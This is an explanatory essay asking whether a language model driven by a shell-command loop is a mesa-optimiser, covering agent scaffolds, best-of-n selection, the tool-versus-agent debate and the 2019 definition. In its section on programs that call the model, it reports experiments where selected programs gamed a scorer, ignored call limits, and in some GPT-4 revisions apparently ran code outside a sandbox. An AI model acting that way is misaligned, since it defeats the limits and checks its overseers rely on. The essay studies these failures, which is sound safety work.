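# Is a language model prompted to pursue a goal through shell commands a mesa-optimiser?

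## The question and the terms it needs

A large language model is a computer program that reads a piece of text and computes how probable each possible continuation is. It can produce letters, essays or computer code by adding one continuation after another. Developers now routinely connect these models to software that carries out what the models write, and people who work on AI safety disagree about how to describe the result. Most of the disagreement arises in one small case, a model prompted to pursue a goal through shell commands.

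A user types "Free ten gigabytes on this disk without deleting any photographs" into a computer. A short script passes this goal to a language model and requests the next shell command. A shell is a program that lets people control a computer by typing commands, for example to list the files in a folder, delete them, or download and start a program. The script runs the command the model returns, adds the computer's response to the model's input, and requests another command. When a command fails, the next one is usually different. Some minutes later, the disk has ten free gigabytes and the photographs are still there.

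Something in that arrangement pursued a goal, but in the purest version of the case the model was trained only to predict text, and the script contains no knowledge of disks. The question is whether the model has become an optimiser, roughly a thing that searches for ways to meet an objective, or whether only the whole arrangement is one. The answer matters because much of AI safety theory concerns *mesa-optimisers*, trained models that search for ways to meet objectives of their own, which nobody chose. If the model in the script is a mesa-optimiser, that theory applies to it directly. If not, the arrangement may still be dangerous, but for different reasons, and it would need different remedies.

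### What a language model computes

Language models work on tokens, which are common whole words and fragments of rarer ones (*highest* may become *high* and *est*). A model gives a probability to a sequence of tokens by multiplying one prediction after another:

P(w₁, …, wₖ) = P(w₁) × P(w₂ | w₁) × … × P(wₖ | w₁, …, wₖ₋₁)

Each factor is the probability of a token given all the tokens before it. A model of English gives *the cat sat* a much higher probability than *sat cat the* (an example from the graduate textbook *Agentic Large Language Models*, by van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026). A model trained to output these factors is a *predictor*.

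The model's *weights* are adjustable numbers that hold what it has learned. A model may have from millions to over a trillion of them. At each position in a text, training compares the model's probabilities with the token that came next and adjusts the weights to make that token more probable, usually by gradient descent. Over trillions of tokens, this increases the sum of log P(uᵢ | uᵢ₋ₖ, …, uᵢ₋₁; Θ), where Θ stands for the weights and k for the number of earlier tokens the model takes as input. The result is a *pretrained model*. Many writers call it a "base model", but that name is unrelated to the base optimiser introduced below.

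During pretraining, the true next token always goes into the following step, even where the model gave a different token a higher probability. In use, there is no true next token to supply, so software *samples* one by drawing at random according to the model's probabilities. It appends this token to the text and runs the model again, so each output becomes part of the next input. One whole run of this process is a *rollout*. Pretraining scores single predictions against existing text and never scores the effects of a rollout.

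The *prompt* is the text that a user or a script supplies, and the *context* is everything the model reads for one prediction, including its own earlier output. The context changes with every token, while the weights stay fixed from one run to the next. The goal in the disk example is a *prompted goal*, meaning that it is stated in the context. Anyone who edits that line of text changes what the system pursues without changing its weights.

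A pretrained model only continues text. Given a question, it may well continue with more questions, as an exam paper would. *Post-training* is the later training that shapes it into an assistant or an agent. Developers train the model on examples of following instructions and using tools correctly, then adjust it towards answers that people (or other models) prefer. Many also apply reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training makes the better-scoring attempts more probable. Reinforcement learning scores whole rollouts, so the case for expecting goals in the weights differs from the case for a model that has only been pretrained. Few commercial systems are still only pretrained models. *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), describes post-training, tool use and surrounding code as standard extensions of the pretrained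 model.

Most of the people who wrote the training text wanted something, such as to sell a car, win an argument or get a server running again. A predictor that continues their text well has to continue it as such a person would. A *simulated character*, also called a persona or simulacrum, is a speaker or actor whose text the model is producing, together with the goals that character appears to have. A transcript of an administrator clearing a disk contains such a character, and the model in the script may only be continuing that transcript.

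### The system around the model

The *loop* is the script, ordinary code that sends the model a prompt, carries out its output, adds the result to the next prompt and repeats. Engineers also call it a scaffold or harness, and van Duijn and colleagues summarise the design as "Agentic LLM = LLM + Harness". The *deployed system* includes the model, prompt, loop and tools, together with any stored files and permissions. Permissions matter because the same model in the same loop can do very different things with a guest account and with an administrator's password.

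An *agent* is a system that chooses actions for their effects and adjusts them as results come in. Current definitions agree on roughly this much but differ on what else is required. *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (2026) requires an agentic system to persist over long periods, work autonomously, have goals, and operate in an open environment that no complete model of the task describes in advance. The disk script would probably not meet the persistence requirement, since it runs for a few minutes and retains nothing afterwards. *Computing with Agentic Oracles* (2026) requires only autonomous goal-directed control or access to an environment, and it explicitly allows for a goal "carried by the query", so the script easily qualifies. All these definitions are based on a system's outward behaviour and require no particular kind of computation inside the model,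 so calling the deployed system an agent doesn't settle whether the model is a mesa-optimiser.

A pretrained model by itself does nothing to a disk. To find out what it could do, evaluators have to supply the prompts, tools, loops or further training that bring out the ability. This is called *elicitation*. A poor result may reflect a weak model or weak elicitation.

### Optimisers, and optimisers that training produces

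*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) introduced the vocabulary of mesa-optimisation. In its strict sense, an *optimiser* searches internally through options for those that score high on an objective it explicitly represents. Gradient descent qualifies because it searches through settings of a network's weights for those that improve the training score, and in that role it is called the *base optimiser*. The network it trains is usually not an optimiser. For example, a network that sorts photographs into cats and dogs applies features it has learned without searching through options.

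Gradient descent could, however, produce weights that carry out a search, because searching helps with the task. Such a model is a *mesa-optimiser* ("mesa" is used as the opposite of "meta", one level down instead of up). The standard by which it ranks its options is its *mesa-objective*. Programmers write the base optimiser's objective, but the mesa-objective comes from training. It is whatever happened to lead to good scores, and it may diverge from the intended objective when conditions change.

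Human beings are the usual illustration. Evolution selects organisms roughly by how well they pass on their genes. Most organisms, such as plants, only carry out responses that selection has built in, but human brains also plan. Astral Codex Ten's *Deceptively Aligned Mesa-Optimizers* (2022) gives the example of hunger, which evolution supplied and which the author worked out how to satisfy by opening the fridge and eating cheese. For most of human history, drives like hunger and lust led fairly reliably to offspring. Contraception weakened that link for the sex drive, and people use it even when they understand why evolution gave them that drive. Evolution is the base optimiser, the brain is the mesa-optimiser, and the drives are its mesa-objective.

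Hubinger and colleagues offer this as "an evocative analogy" and to some extent an existence proof, and they do not expect it to withstand close scrutiny. It is still useful for the disk script because it shows where a mesa-objective would have to be. Hunger is in a person's brain before and after anyone gives them an instruction, whereas the goal of freeing ten gigabytes was typed in by the user. If the pretrained model has a mesa-objective in the way that people have drives, that objective was in place before the user typed anything, and it probably has little to do with disks.

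### Three questions that people run together

Arguments about such systems tend to mix three questions: whether the model is an optimiser, whether the deployed system acts as one, and whether either is dangerous.

We would have to know what computation the model's weights carry out to settle whether the model is an optimiser. The effects of its commands, such as a disk filling and emptying, are weak evidence, since a model that searches through possible commands could print the same line as one that reproduces what administrators usually type after a given error message. Observation is the right method for the deployed system. An evaluator can block one route to the goal and see whether the system finds another, and can give it a different goal and see whether its behaviour changes to match.

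How dangerous a system is also depends on its goal, how capable it is, what it has permission to access, and whether anyone can stop it. A chess program that searches and scores millions of positions is an optimiser on the strict definition, but it is harmless. A single mistaken command can wipe a disk without any optimisation. A deployed system can therefore be unsafe even if its model is not a mesa-optimiser. A model that is one would not by itself make the system dangerous, but it would make possible a kind of failure that changing the prompt cannot fix.

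### The dispute over tools and oracles

People argued about a similar separation before language models could write usable commands. Two early proposals were the oracle, an AI that only answers questions, and the tool. Karnofsky (2012), then co-executive director of the charity evaluator GiveWell, argued for the tool in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, a review of an organisation that expected advanced AI to maximise a utility function, a numerical measure of how good an outcome is. His example of a tool was Google Maps, which considers many routes, scores each one, and displays the best. An agent and a tool both start by calculating which action would maximise some quantity. The agent then carries out the action, while the tool presents the calculation to a person. Karnofsky argued that wherever programmers can separate the two steps, they can choose to build the tool, and that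 nothing in such a program gives it a reason to deceive. He distinguished tools from the oracles under discussion at the time, which people pictured as confined agents with their own utility functions.

In the later vocabulary, Karnofsky's tool is an optimiser but not an agent. It is not a mesa-optimiser, because programmers wrote its search by hand. The disk script may turn out to be an agent whose model is not an optimiser.

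Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Singularity Institute replied the same year that tool AI is neither trivial to build nor the obvious way for AI to develop. He was worried partly about the display step, because a program that selects explanations for a human reader is choosing outputs for their effect on that person, and the right effect is hard to specify. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) makes a related point about oracles, that their answers affect the world through the users who act on them, and that a prediction can change the probability of what it predicts. In *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About* (2016), Karnofsky recalled that he had once guessed that the difference between tools and agents explained why so few AI experts seemed worried. He no longer believed that the experts had strong reasons for their calm, but this change of mind leaves the 2012 argument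 about program design largely unaffected.

The writer Gwern made a different objection to the proposal. In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, Gwern grants that tools might be safer but argues that agents will outcompete them anyway, partly for economic reasons. If a human supervisor accounts for half the delay in each trading decision, better software can at most double the speed of trading, so the pressure to remove the supervisor grows as the software improves. Gwern also argues that agents will be more intelligent, because a system that can choose which data to study, how long to compute and which outside resources to consult will learn more than one that cannot. And since an agent can always choose just to answer questions, the best agent should do at least as well as the best tool, provided it has enough data to learn when acting does not help. These performance advantages are a reason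 to expect people to build agents, even though they don't show that agents are safe.

In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) proposed thinking about a range of AI services instead of the mind of a single rational agent. Studies of superintelligence had typically relied on the single-agent model, which was first made to idealise human decision makers and which many on both sides accepted.

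Language models then complicated everyone's categories. A pretrained model looks like a tool because it has no hand-written utility function and outputs text for someone to read. Karnofsky's two steps are separable here, which lets the model be used as a tool but also makes it easy to turn into an agent. The step that executes the action is a few lines of script, and someone other than the developer can write them. Karnofsky had considered people who would build agents in a race for power, and thought security measures should stop them, but he had not pictured the conversion taking only an afternoon. Gwern, who thought of agents as products of reinforcement learning, added a note that the danger of planning inside a tool had seemed mostly theoretical until GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, imitated agents well despite being trained only to predict text.

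A 2023 forum post, *Can we evaluate the tool versus agent AGI prediction*, credited Karnofsky with roughly foreseeing generative AI but judged that Gwern's prediction was winning, since developers were turning the new models into agents as fast as they could. Later events favour that verdict. One feat that Genewein and colleagues list is the translation of a 500,000-line program into another programming language in under two weeks. In the discussion under the post, one participant noted that older pessimists had expected an AI told to fill a cauldron to flood the room to make sure it was full, whereas chatbots mostly understood such requests with common sense. Another replied that such a model might pick up agency and deception from its training text without anyone asking for them, which would make it harder to predict than a program with an explicit objective.

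*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) also revives the oracle, in a more careful form. It proposes a predictor whose training never rewards it for the consequences of its answers, and it separates predicting what agents will do from being an agent. Any agency the system needs goes into explicit outer code, which people can inspect. The paper proves, under stated assumptions, that training is unlikely to produce a predictor that is dangerous in its own right. The proof does not cover ordinary pretrained models. The proposed predictor learns from statements marked either as fact or as somebody's claim, while ordinary pretraining imitates human writing without that distinction and so, Bengio and colleagues think, plausibly imitates human drives too. They also note that their guarantees do not rule out using the proposed predictor as part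 of an agentic system.

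## How a loop makes a text predictor pursue a goal

The outer code that turns a predictor into an agent can be very short. Willison (2023), in *hubcap.php*, points to a 24-line script by the programmer Dave Hulbert. It works like the script in the disk example, except that it waits three seconds before running each command so that the user can press Ctrl+C if something looks alarming. Hulbert (2023), in *Hubcap*, calls the program little more than a demo and suggests using it for chores such as shrinking every video in a folder. He also advises setting a budget, because the script may get stuck and use up the user's credit with OpenAI, whose models it calls.

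### Hubcap step by step

Hulbert wrote the script in PHP, and jefftriplett translated it into Python. Simplified, the steps are these:

```
context = INSTRUCTIONS + "GOAL: " + goal + "What is your overall plan?"
context = context + model(context)

repeat:
    context = context + "What is the next command?"
    command = model(context)
    if command is "DONE": stop
    wait 3 seconds
    output, return_code = run_in_shell(command)
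    context = context + command + output + return_code
```

The instructions tell the model that it is a coding agent, show how to read and write a file through the shell, and ask for "the next command required to progress your goal", or the word DONE when it has finished. The first request is only for a plan. The script never uses the plan, but the plan stays in the context and makes commands that fit it more probable. After that, the shell runs each command the model writes, and the script adds the output, including any error messages, and a return code, which is zero if the command succeeded, to the context before the next request.

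Suppose the goal is again to free ten gigabytes without deleting any photographs, and the model's plan is to find large folders and clear out whatever the computer can rebuild. An invented but typical run might go like this:

| Step | Model's output | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | `df -h /` (show free space) | 3 GB free |
| 2 | `du -sh ~/* ~/.cache` (show folder sizes) | Pictures 92 GB, .cache 14 GB, Documents 6 GB |
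| 3 | `apt-get clean` (delete old installation files) | Permission denied, return code 100 |
| 4 | `rm -rf ~/.cache/*` (empty the cache folder) | No output, return code 0 |
| 5 | `df -h /` | 17 GB free |
| 6 | `DONE` | The script stops |

At step 3, the script only added a permission error to the text. People who write about computers usually try a different approach after an error like that, so a model trained on their writing gives a high probability to a different approach. To an observer, the system met an obstacle and went round it.

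The run ended because the model output a particular word. The script never compares the free space with the ten gigabytes or checks whether files are photographs. On many Linux machines the cache folder holds small preview copies of the user's pictures, and the script has no rule for whether deleting those breaks the instruction. The check for the stop word is also crude, since in the Python version "DONE." with a full stop would go to the shell as a command and produce an error.

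Hulbert's script called chat models, which post-training had already taught to follow instructions. A model that has only been pretrained needs a different prompt. The script can write the opening of a document that a sensible command would naturally continue, for instance a log headed "How I freed ten gigabytes without losing any photos", followed by a shell prompt. It also has to cut the model off at the end of the line. Otherwise the model will go on to write the computer's reply, then more commands and replies, until the log describes a cleaned disk even though no command has run. The loop prevents this by inserting the computer's real reply after each command, in place of the one the model would have predicted.

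### What each part supplies

If the user leaves out the goal, the model still produces plausible commands, but they don't lead towards any particular result.

Without the appended history, every request would be the same, and the model would be as likely to return `df -h /` on the fiftieth request as on the first. The context is therefore the system's memory. Files can extend it, since one command can write a note to disk and a later command can read it. This matters on long jobs because a model can read only a limited amount of text at once. In DeepSWE, a benchmark of long software tasks, a run that overflows the model's context window counts as a failure, according to Epoch AI. Today's coding agents mostly add to the end of the context without changing earlier text. One reason, according to Willison, is that providers charge less for input they have recently processed, and any change near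 the beginning loses the discount.

The shell lets the model act. A shell can start any program, so one general tool replaces dozens of special ones, and a command can even launch the script again with a new goal. The command output provides feedback. If the script discarded it, the model could still issue commands, but it would have no information about how earlier ones had changed the disk. Repeating the call lets the model persist, since each call yields a single command and most goals need more than one.

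The weights supply the rest, namely knowledge of what `du` does, which folders are safe to empty, and what to try after an error. Willison (2025) defines agents as language models "calling tools in a loop to achieve a goal", and by this definition none of the parts is an agent by itself.

### Predicting a command and choosing one

A *policy* is a rule that gives an action, or probabilities over actions, for each situation. Write g for the goal, aₜ for the command at step t and oₜ for its output. The history before step t is hₜ = (a₁, o₁, …, aₜ₋₁, oₜ₋₁), and the policy of the hubcap system is

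P(aₜ | g, hₜ)

This is the probability that the model gives to the next command as a continuation of the text so far. Textbook decision-makers follow another rule. They have a utility function U, and they choose

a* = argmaxₐ E[U | g, hₜ, a]

the command with the highest expected utility. The first rule contains no U, and nothing in it compares commands by their consequences.

The command a model rates most probable can be very unlikely to succeed. Suppose that after the permission error the model gives a probability of 0.60 to retrying the command with administrator's rights, 0.30 to emptying the cache, and 0.10 to everything else. People usually retry, but here that requires a password and nobody is there to type one, so it works only 5% of the time. Emptying the cache works 95% of the time, and everything else works 20% of the time. A maximiser of expected utility empties the cache and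 succeeds 95% of the time. Sampling from the model succeeds with probability 0.60 × 0.05 + 0.30 × 0.95 + 0.10 × 0.20, or about 34%. Always taking the model's most probable command succeeds only 5% of the time.

In practice the gap is usually smaller than this, because people who wrote down a goal and then a command mostly wrote commands that helped. Conditioning on the goal therefore makes useful actions more likely without anything having to score them. Whether the model is a mesa-optimiser depends on whether its weights do something like the second calculation on the way to the first, and the formula doesn't show this because it describes only the model's output.

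### What retries do to the odds

Feedback also makes up for many wrong choices. Suppose a model gets each step of a ten-step task right 80% of the time. If it has to write all ten commands in advance, the chance that every one is right is 0.8¹⁰, or 11%. If a loop instead shows the same model each failure and allows three tries per step, each still 80% likely to succeed, the chance that all three fail is 0.2³ = 0.008. The whole task then succeeds with probability 0.992¹⁰, or 92%, and a full run needs about twelve commands on average instead of ten.

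This calculation assumes that failures are visible, independent and reversible. Relaxing these assumptions lowers the figure quickly:

- Suppose one failure in ten either goes unnoticed or does damage that no later command can undo. The chance of finishing drops from 92% to 74%.
- Suppose instead that half of the first-try failures come from something the model doesn't know, so that it fails at those steps however often it tries. The chance drops to 34%.
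- If every failure is of that kind, retrying is useless and the chance is back at 11%.

Real failures are far from independent. *Large Language Monkeys* (Brown, Juravsky and colleagues, 2024) tested repeated attempts on SWE-bench Lite, a set of real issues from open-source software projects, using DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct with its weights unchanged. One attempt per issue solved 15.9% of them. With 250 attempts, at least one was correct for 56% of the issues, compared with 43% for the best single-attempt system of the time. But if every attempt at every issue had had an independent 15.9% chance of success, thirty attempts would have solved more than 99% of the issues. Repetition helps with issues the model can sometimes solve, but 44% were still unsolved after 250 attempts.

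Brown and colleagues also point out that extra attempts directly improve performance in fields like coding and formal proof, where a computer can check the answer. In other fields, somebody has to find the one good solution among 250 attempts.

### Adding a search outside the model

The hubcap script runs the first command it gets. A slightly longer script can draw several commands from the model, score each, and run only the highest-scoring one, a method engineers call *best-of-n*. For the disk task, the script might try sixteen commands on disposable copies of the disk and keep the one that frees the most space. The model still only supplies candidates, but ordinary code now compares them against an explicit objective, which the hubcap script never does.

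How far can this selection move the system from what the model would do alone? The usual measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. Write π(y) for the model's probability of output y and π⁽ⁿ⁾(y) for its probability after selection. The divergence is the average of ln(π⁽ⁿ⁾(y)/π(y)) over the selected outputs, in units called nats. Many papers stated that it equals ln n − (n − 1)/n. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, proved that this expression is only an upper limit:

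D(π⁽ⁿ⁾ ‖ π) ≤ ln n − (n − 1)/n

For n = 16 the limit is ln 16 − 15/16, or 1.84 nats, but the true divergence can be much lower. In one of their examples, a model has two equally probable outputs, one good and one bad. The bad output is selected only if every draw is bad, and the probability of that in sixteen draws is 1 in 65,536. The divergence is still only 0.69 nats, and it can never exceed ln 2 however many draws the script makes, because the good output already had a probability of one half. When every individual output is very unlikely, as with long texts, the old formula is nearly exact.

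Beirami and colleagues also show that the selected output beats a single fresh draw at most n/(n + 1) of the time. For n = 16 that is 16/17, or 94%. When there are no ties, this follows because each of the seventeen draws is equally likely to be the best.

Their formula for π⁽ⁿ⁾ implies that selection can make an output at most n times as probable. With n = 16, a command that the model would produce once in a million draws stays below sixteen in a million. But these factors multiply over a run. Ten steps of best-of-16 can make a particular sequence of commands up to 16¹⁰ times as probable, about a trillion times, and the limit on the divergence rises to 18.4 nats. A search that is weak at each step can therefore produce whole runs that the model alone would practically never produce.

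The direction of the shift depends on the scorer. Suppose the scorer counts gigabytes freed and its programmer forgot about the photographs. Deleting the Pictures folder would free 92 GB, far more than any other command in the example, though the user has forbidden it in the prompt. If the model proposes that deletion 2% of the time, hubcap would run it at one step in fifty. With sixteen draws per step, the deletion would appear at least once in 28% of steps, and the scorer would pick it each time.

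### Programs that call the model

In best-of-n the search is fixed. A program can also divide a job into sub-tasks, call the model separately on each, and combine the results however its programmer chooses. One can also ask a language model to design such a program, as Zelikman, Lorch and colleagues (2023) did with GPT-4 in *Self-Taught Optimizer (STOP)*.

They started with a short program, the *seed improver*. It takes a piece of code and a utility function that scores code, asks the model for several improved versions, and returns the one with the highest score. Formally, an improver I takes a utility u, a starting solution s and a language model L, and returns a new solution I(u, s, L). An improver is good if its results are good, so Zelikman and colleagues scored improvers by a *meta-utility*, the average utility of the solutions they return over a set D of tasks:

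û(I) = (1/|D|) Σ u(I(u, s, L))

An improver is itself a piece of code, so it can be its own input. Each round applies the current improver to its own source code, with the meta-utility as the score:

Iₜ = Iₜ₋₁(û, Iₜ₋₁, L)

The main test task was learning parity with noise, in which a program has to work out which bits of a string determine a label when some of the labels are wrong. With GPT-4, the average score on fresh instances rose over one to three rounds of self-improvement. Zelikman and colleagues then took one of the better improvers, after four rounds, and tried it on five tasks that had not been used to develop it. It beat the seed improver on all five. On 3SAT, in which a program must find values that make a logical formula true, the score rose from 21% to 75%. On a quadratic assignment problem it rose only from 20.6% to 22.1%. Because they chose a good improver for this test, the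 results show what the method can achieve rather than how an average run performs.

GPT-4 proposed several well-known search methods for the improver. The most common was beam search, which keeps the few best attempts so far and extends each one. Others were genetic algorithms and simulated annealing, which sometimes accepts a worse solution to escape a dead end. GPT-4 also proposed improving a program one function at a time. As in the retry calculation, the chance of getting every part right in one attempt falls steeply as the number of parts grows, but the chance of fixing one given part doesn't.

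GPT-4's weights stayed the same throughout, so Zelikman and colleagues say this is not full recursive self-improvement. The results still depended heavily on the quality of the model. With GPT-3.5 in the same set-up, average performance fell, and only 12% of 25 runs improved by at least 3%. Performance also fell with Mixtral, an openly available model. An outer search builds on a model's good suggestions, but if most suggestions damage the code, further rounds can make it worse.

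Their experiment also produced real cases like that of the forgotten photographs. One scoring function was written for answers in a certain format, and a program that returned them in another format received an "accuracy" of over 1000%. When the experimenters did not strictly enforce limits on the number of model calls, most programs kept to them at first, but those that ignored the limits scored better, so the improver selected them. Selection on the score is enough to produce this, even if no component wants to break the rules. In a further test, GPT-4 wrote 10,000 independent revisions of the seed improver, and 0.42% of them appeared to run code outside the sandbox, a restricted area meant to contain it. The reason given in the code comments was typically efficiency. A warning in the prompt made no statistically significant difference.

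### Why the early loops stalled

The best-known loops of 2023, Auto-GPT and BabyAGI, did much worse than all this might suggest. Each took an objective, had a model draw up a list of tasks, and worked through the list. A reviewer for Tom's Hardware who tried both found no practical use that they handled well. Sequoia Capital's *Agents on the Brain*, an investor's survey, reported that such agents kept repeating the same sub-task or got stuck on a step they had made up, with little outside feedback to correct them.

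Retries don't help when failure is hard to see and the attempts aren't independent. A web search returns a page of text whether or not it has brought the objective any closer, so a failed search can look like a successful one. The same weights produce every attempt, and failed attempts stay in the context, where they can make similar ones more likely. Predictors are especially prone to this kind of repetition, as they are to several other errors.

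People disagreed at the time about whether to blame the loop or the model. A forum comment titled *But what about those improvements also running GPT-6?* blamed the model. The commenter argued that a truly general intelligence would have made even the dumbest wrapper work, so the fault lay in the frozen weights and a better wrapper could not fix it. The commenter added that some silly one-line change to Auto-GPT might soon prove this wrong.

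Results since then mostly suggest that the model was more to blame than the loop. The loops have if anything become simpler, while developers have trained newer models specifically to write code and use tools. A faulty wrapper can still make a good model fail. Mann's *Code Golf* describes an agent with one shell tool, written in five lines of PHP. The way the script captured error messages broke some multi-line commands, and an eight-character fix removed a class of failed retries.

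### The thin loops of current coding agents

The clearest example of a thin loop is mini-SWE-agent, from the team behind the SWE-bench tests. Gulati (2025), in *Notes on mini-swe-agent*, read its code and found a core loop of about 100 lines. The loop gets an action from the model, runs it in bash (a common shell), returns the result, and repeats until the task is complete. Bash is its only tool, and the version Gulati read searched the model's answer for the command. The design is the same as hubcap's, apart from better error handling and limits. *mini-swe-agent 2.3.0*, the description of a 2026 release, lists Meta, NVIDIA and Stanford University among its users.

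SWE-bench uses this loop to compare models on SWE-bench Verified, 500 real software issues that human annotators have checked for clarity and solvability. Because every model runs in the same minimal loop, differences in score should come from the models. Vals AI's *SWE-bench Verified* (2026) does the same, and its results show how much depends on the model:

| Model | Loop | Issues solved |
|---|---|---|
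| Claude Opus 5 | mini-SWE-agent | 97.0% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 | mini-SWE-agent | 96.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | mini-SWE-agent | 88.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Claude Code | 85.8% |
| GPT 5.5 | mini-SWE-agent | 82.6% |
| GPT 5.5 | Codex | 76.4% |
| GPT 5 | mini-SWE-agent | 69.0% |
| Command A | mini-SWE-agent | 7.8% |

Changing the model within the same loop moves the score from 7.8% to 97.0%, while changing only the loop moves it by three to six points. In both pairs here, the thin loop does better than the model developer's own commercial product. That comparison isn't quite fair, because Claude Opus 4.8 took over nine minutes and cost $1.92 per task in the thin loop, against a little over two minutes and $0.67 in Claude Code, so some of its lead may come from the extra computation. Vals AI has since retired the test because scores are so close to the maximum. DeepSWE, which has 113 longer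 tasks written from scratch, also runs all its current entries through mini-SWE-agent.

Terminal-Bench's *Terminus* (2025) describes another thin design, an agent whose only tool is a terminal that it operates by sending keystrokes. It never asks the user anything. When its makers released it, only Claude Code scored higher on their benchmark of terminal tasks.

All of these scores come from models with extensive post-training. They show that a loop needs very little code if the model is good, but we can't tell from them how a model trained only on text prediction would do in the same loop.

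Developers have begun to put a second loop around the first. *The Coming Loop* (Ronacher, June 2026) describes this pattern. In the inner loop, the model calls tools until it reports that it has finished. The outer loop then checks whether the work should continue. If so, it can send another message, start a fresh session or pass the task to another machine. The signal for continuing can come from a test or from another language model's assessment, and Ronacher thinks it only has to be good enough to drive one more round.

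In Ronacher's experience this works astonishingly well for translating programs between languages, for security scanning, and for speeding up code, where a machine can try a change, measure it and throw it away. The retry calculation explains why, since most of these failures are visible and easy to undo. Ronacher thinks measurement matters less than the fact that such work either transforms existing code or produces results nobody needs to keep for long.

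He has had little success with code that he wants to last. Models tend to respond to each local failure by adding a local defence, and in a loop these defences accumulate until the program looks sturdier but is harder to understand. Every round may pass its check while the code gets worse in ways that no check measures. In hubcap, a person looks at the disk to judge the result after the model outputs DONE, whereas in the double loop another machine judges it.

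## Which part of the system meets the definition of a mesa-optimiser

Hubinger and colleagues define a mesa-optimiser as a learned algorithm that is itself an optimiser. This definition has three conditions. Under the selection condition, a base optimiser must have selected the algorithm by searching through possible algorithms for one that does well at a task. Under the search condition, the algorithm must itself search, while it runs, through options such as outputs, plans or strategies. Under the objective condition, it must explicitly represent the objective it uses to score those options.

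A thing can meet one condition and fail another. A bottle cap is a product of optimisation, because somebody designed it by considering possible ways to keep water in a bottle. But it runs no search, and Hubinger and colleagues use it to show that having a useful effect doesn't make something an optimiser. Google Maps does search for routes and score them, but it fails the selection condition because programmers wrote its search by hand.

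### The objective a system appears to have

Hubinger and colleagues distinguish a system's mesa-objective from its *behavioural objective*, which is the objective it appears to pursue. Formally, the behavioural objective is what perfect inverse reinforcement learning would recover. Inverse reinforcement learning observes behaviour and infers which reward it maximises. Even a brick has a behavioural objective, since an observer can give a score of 1 to whatever the brick does and 0 to everything else. A mesa-objective has to be one that the model uses internally. The disk script's behavioural objective is clearly to have ten gigabytes free and the photographs intact, but it doesn't follow that anything in the model ranks commands by that objective.

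In a 2021 episode of AXRP, a podcast about AI safety research, Hubinger gave OpenAI Five as a likely example of this gap. OpenAI Five played the video game Dota 2 at roughly professional level and behaved as if it was trying to win. Hubinger guessed that it consisted mostly of heuristics that training had kept because they helped it win, and that it had no very coherent internal objective.

The host, Daniel Filan, asked whether behaviour might then be a better basis for a definition, since gradient descent mostly selects networks for what they output. Hubinger answered with an example in which a network is trained to reach the end of small mazes, where a green arrow always marks the end. One network might learn to go to the end and another to go to the arrow, and they would behave the same way during training. In a larger maze with the arrow somewhere in the middle, they would go to different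 places. Which network training produces depends on the internal structures that gradient descent favours, so a purely behavioural definition can't help to predict it. This is a good reason for safety researchers to want the strict definition. But relying on internal structures also makes that definition hard to apply, because a log of shell commands doesn't contain the necessary evidence.

Hubinger and colleagues apply the term "mesa-optimiser" to the network itself when it carries out an optimisation process, and they warn against picturing "some emergent subagent" inside it. The administrator whose style the model may be imitating in the disk transcript is therefore not a candidate, however purposeful that character sounds, because a candidate has to run an algorithm.

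### Four candidates

In the disk example, the mesa-optimiser might be the weights, a single forward pass, a rollout under the prompted goal, or the deployed system. A *forward pass* is one run of the network, which takes the text so far and outputs probabilities for the next token, so writing a ten-token command takes ten forward passes.

| Candidate | Did a base optimiser select it? | Does it search internally? | Does it explicitly represent its objective? | Strict verdict |
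|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Yes, gradient descent did | Unknown; depends on the computation they produce | Unknown | Open |
| One forward pass | Yes, through the weights | Unknown; a search would have to fit into a fixed number of steps | Unknown | Open |
| Rollout under a prompted goal | In part; training set the weights, but a user wrote the goal | Sometimes, if the model writes out options and compares them | The goal is in the text, but may not do any scoring | Disputed |
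| Deployed system | No; people wrote the loop and the prompt | With best-of-n, yes; in hubcap, only if the model does | With best-of-n, yes, in the scoring code | Not a mesa-optimiser, though it may be an optimiser |

People who ask whether a model is a mesa-optimiser mean the computation that happens when software runs the model's weights, one forward pass at a time. The weights themselves are stored numbers and don't search for anything. Distinguishing them from the forward pass is still useful because a model might search in some passes and not in others. For example, it hardly needs a search to complete `apt-get cl` with `ean`, but it might use one to choose the first token of a new command after an error.

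A system that searches only occasionally still seems to meet the definition. Filan pointed out on AXRP that people do much of what they do on autopilot, and asked whether a person still counts as a mesa-optimiser. Hubinger thought so, though he didn't consider people a central example. People clearly search and plan at least some of the time, and comparing every option before every movement would take far too much computation.

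We can't determine from the definition alone whether any pass of an actual model searches. That is a factual question, and in 2019 Hubinger and colleagues expected it to be hard to answer for any given network, partly because networks are difficult to interpret and partly because nobody had a general and precise definition of "optimiser".

### Why the whole system fails the selection condition

The deployed system is the easiest candidate to rule out, even though it looks the most like something with a goal. Gradient descent produced only its language model. Hulbert wrote hubcap's loop by hand, and each user supplies the goal.

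Adding best-of-n makes the system clearly an optimiser, but still not a mesa-optimiser, because the search is hand-written rather than learned. Hubinger and colleagues describe the best Go and chess programs of their time similarly, as hand-written tree search that uses learned heuristics. They also suggest that strong hand-written search could make a network less likely to learn its own search, because learning one would improve performance less.

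It matters who wrote a search, even though it does the same work either way, because a mesa-objective can be wrong without anyone ever having seen it. The scorer that left out the photographs is also wrong, but its mistake is in a line of code that somebody can read and correct.

The selection condition is unclear in some cases, such as programs written by people. On AXRP, Filan described an imaginary maze program and called it a mesa-optimiser because he had done some optimisation to come up with it. Hubinger answered Filan's next question without objecting to the label. If human programmers count as base optimisers, then Google Maps and the disk script with a scorer are both mesa-optimisers. That reading doesn't fit the 2019 definition well, because its base optimiser is conventionally gradient descent and programmers do not directly specify the mesa-objective.

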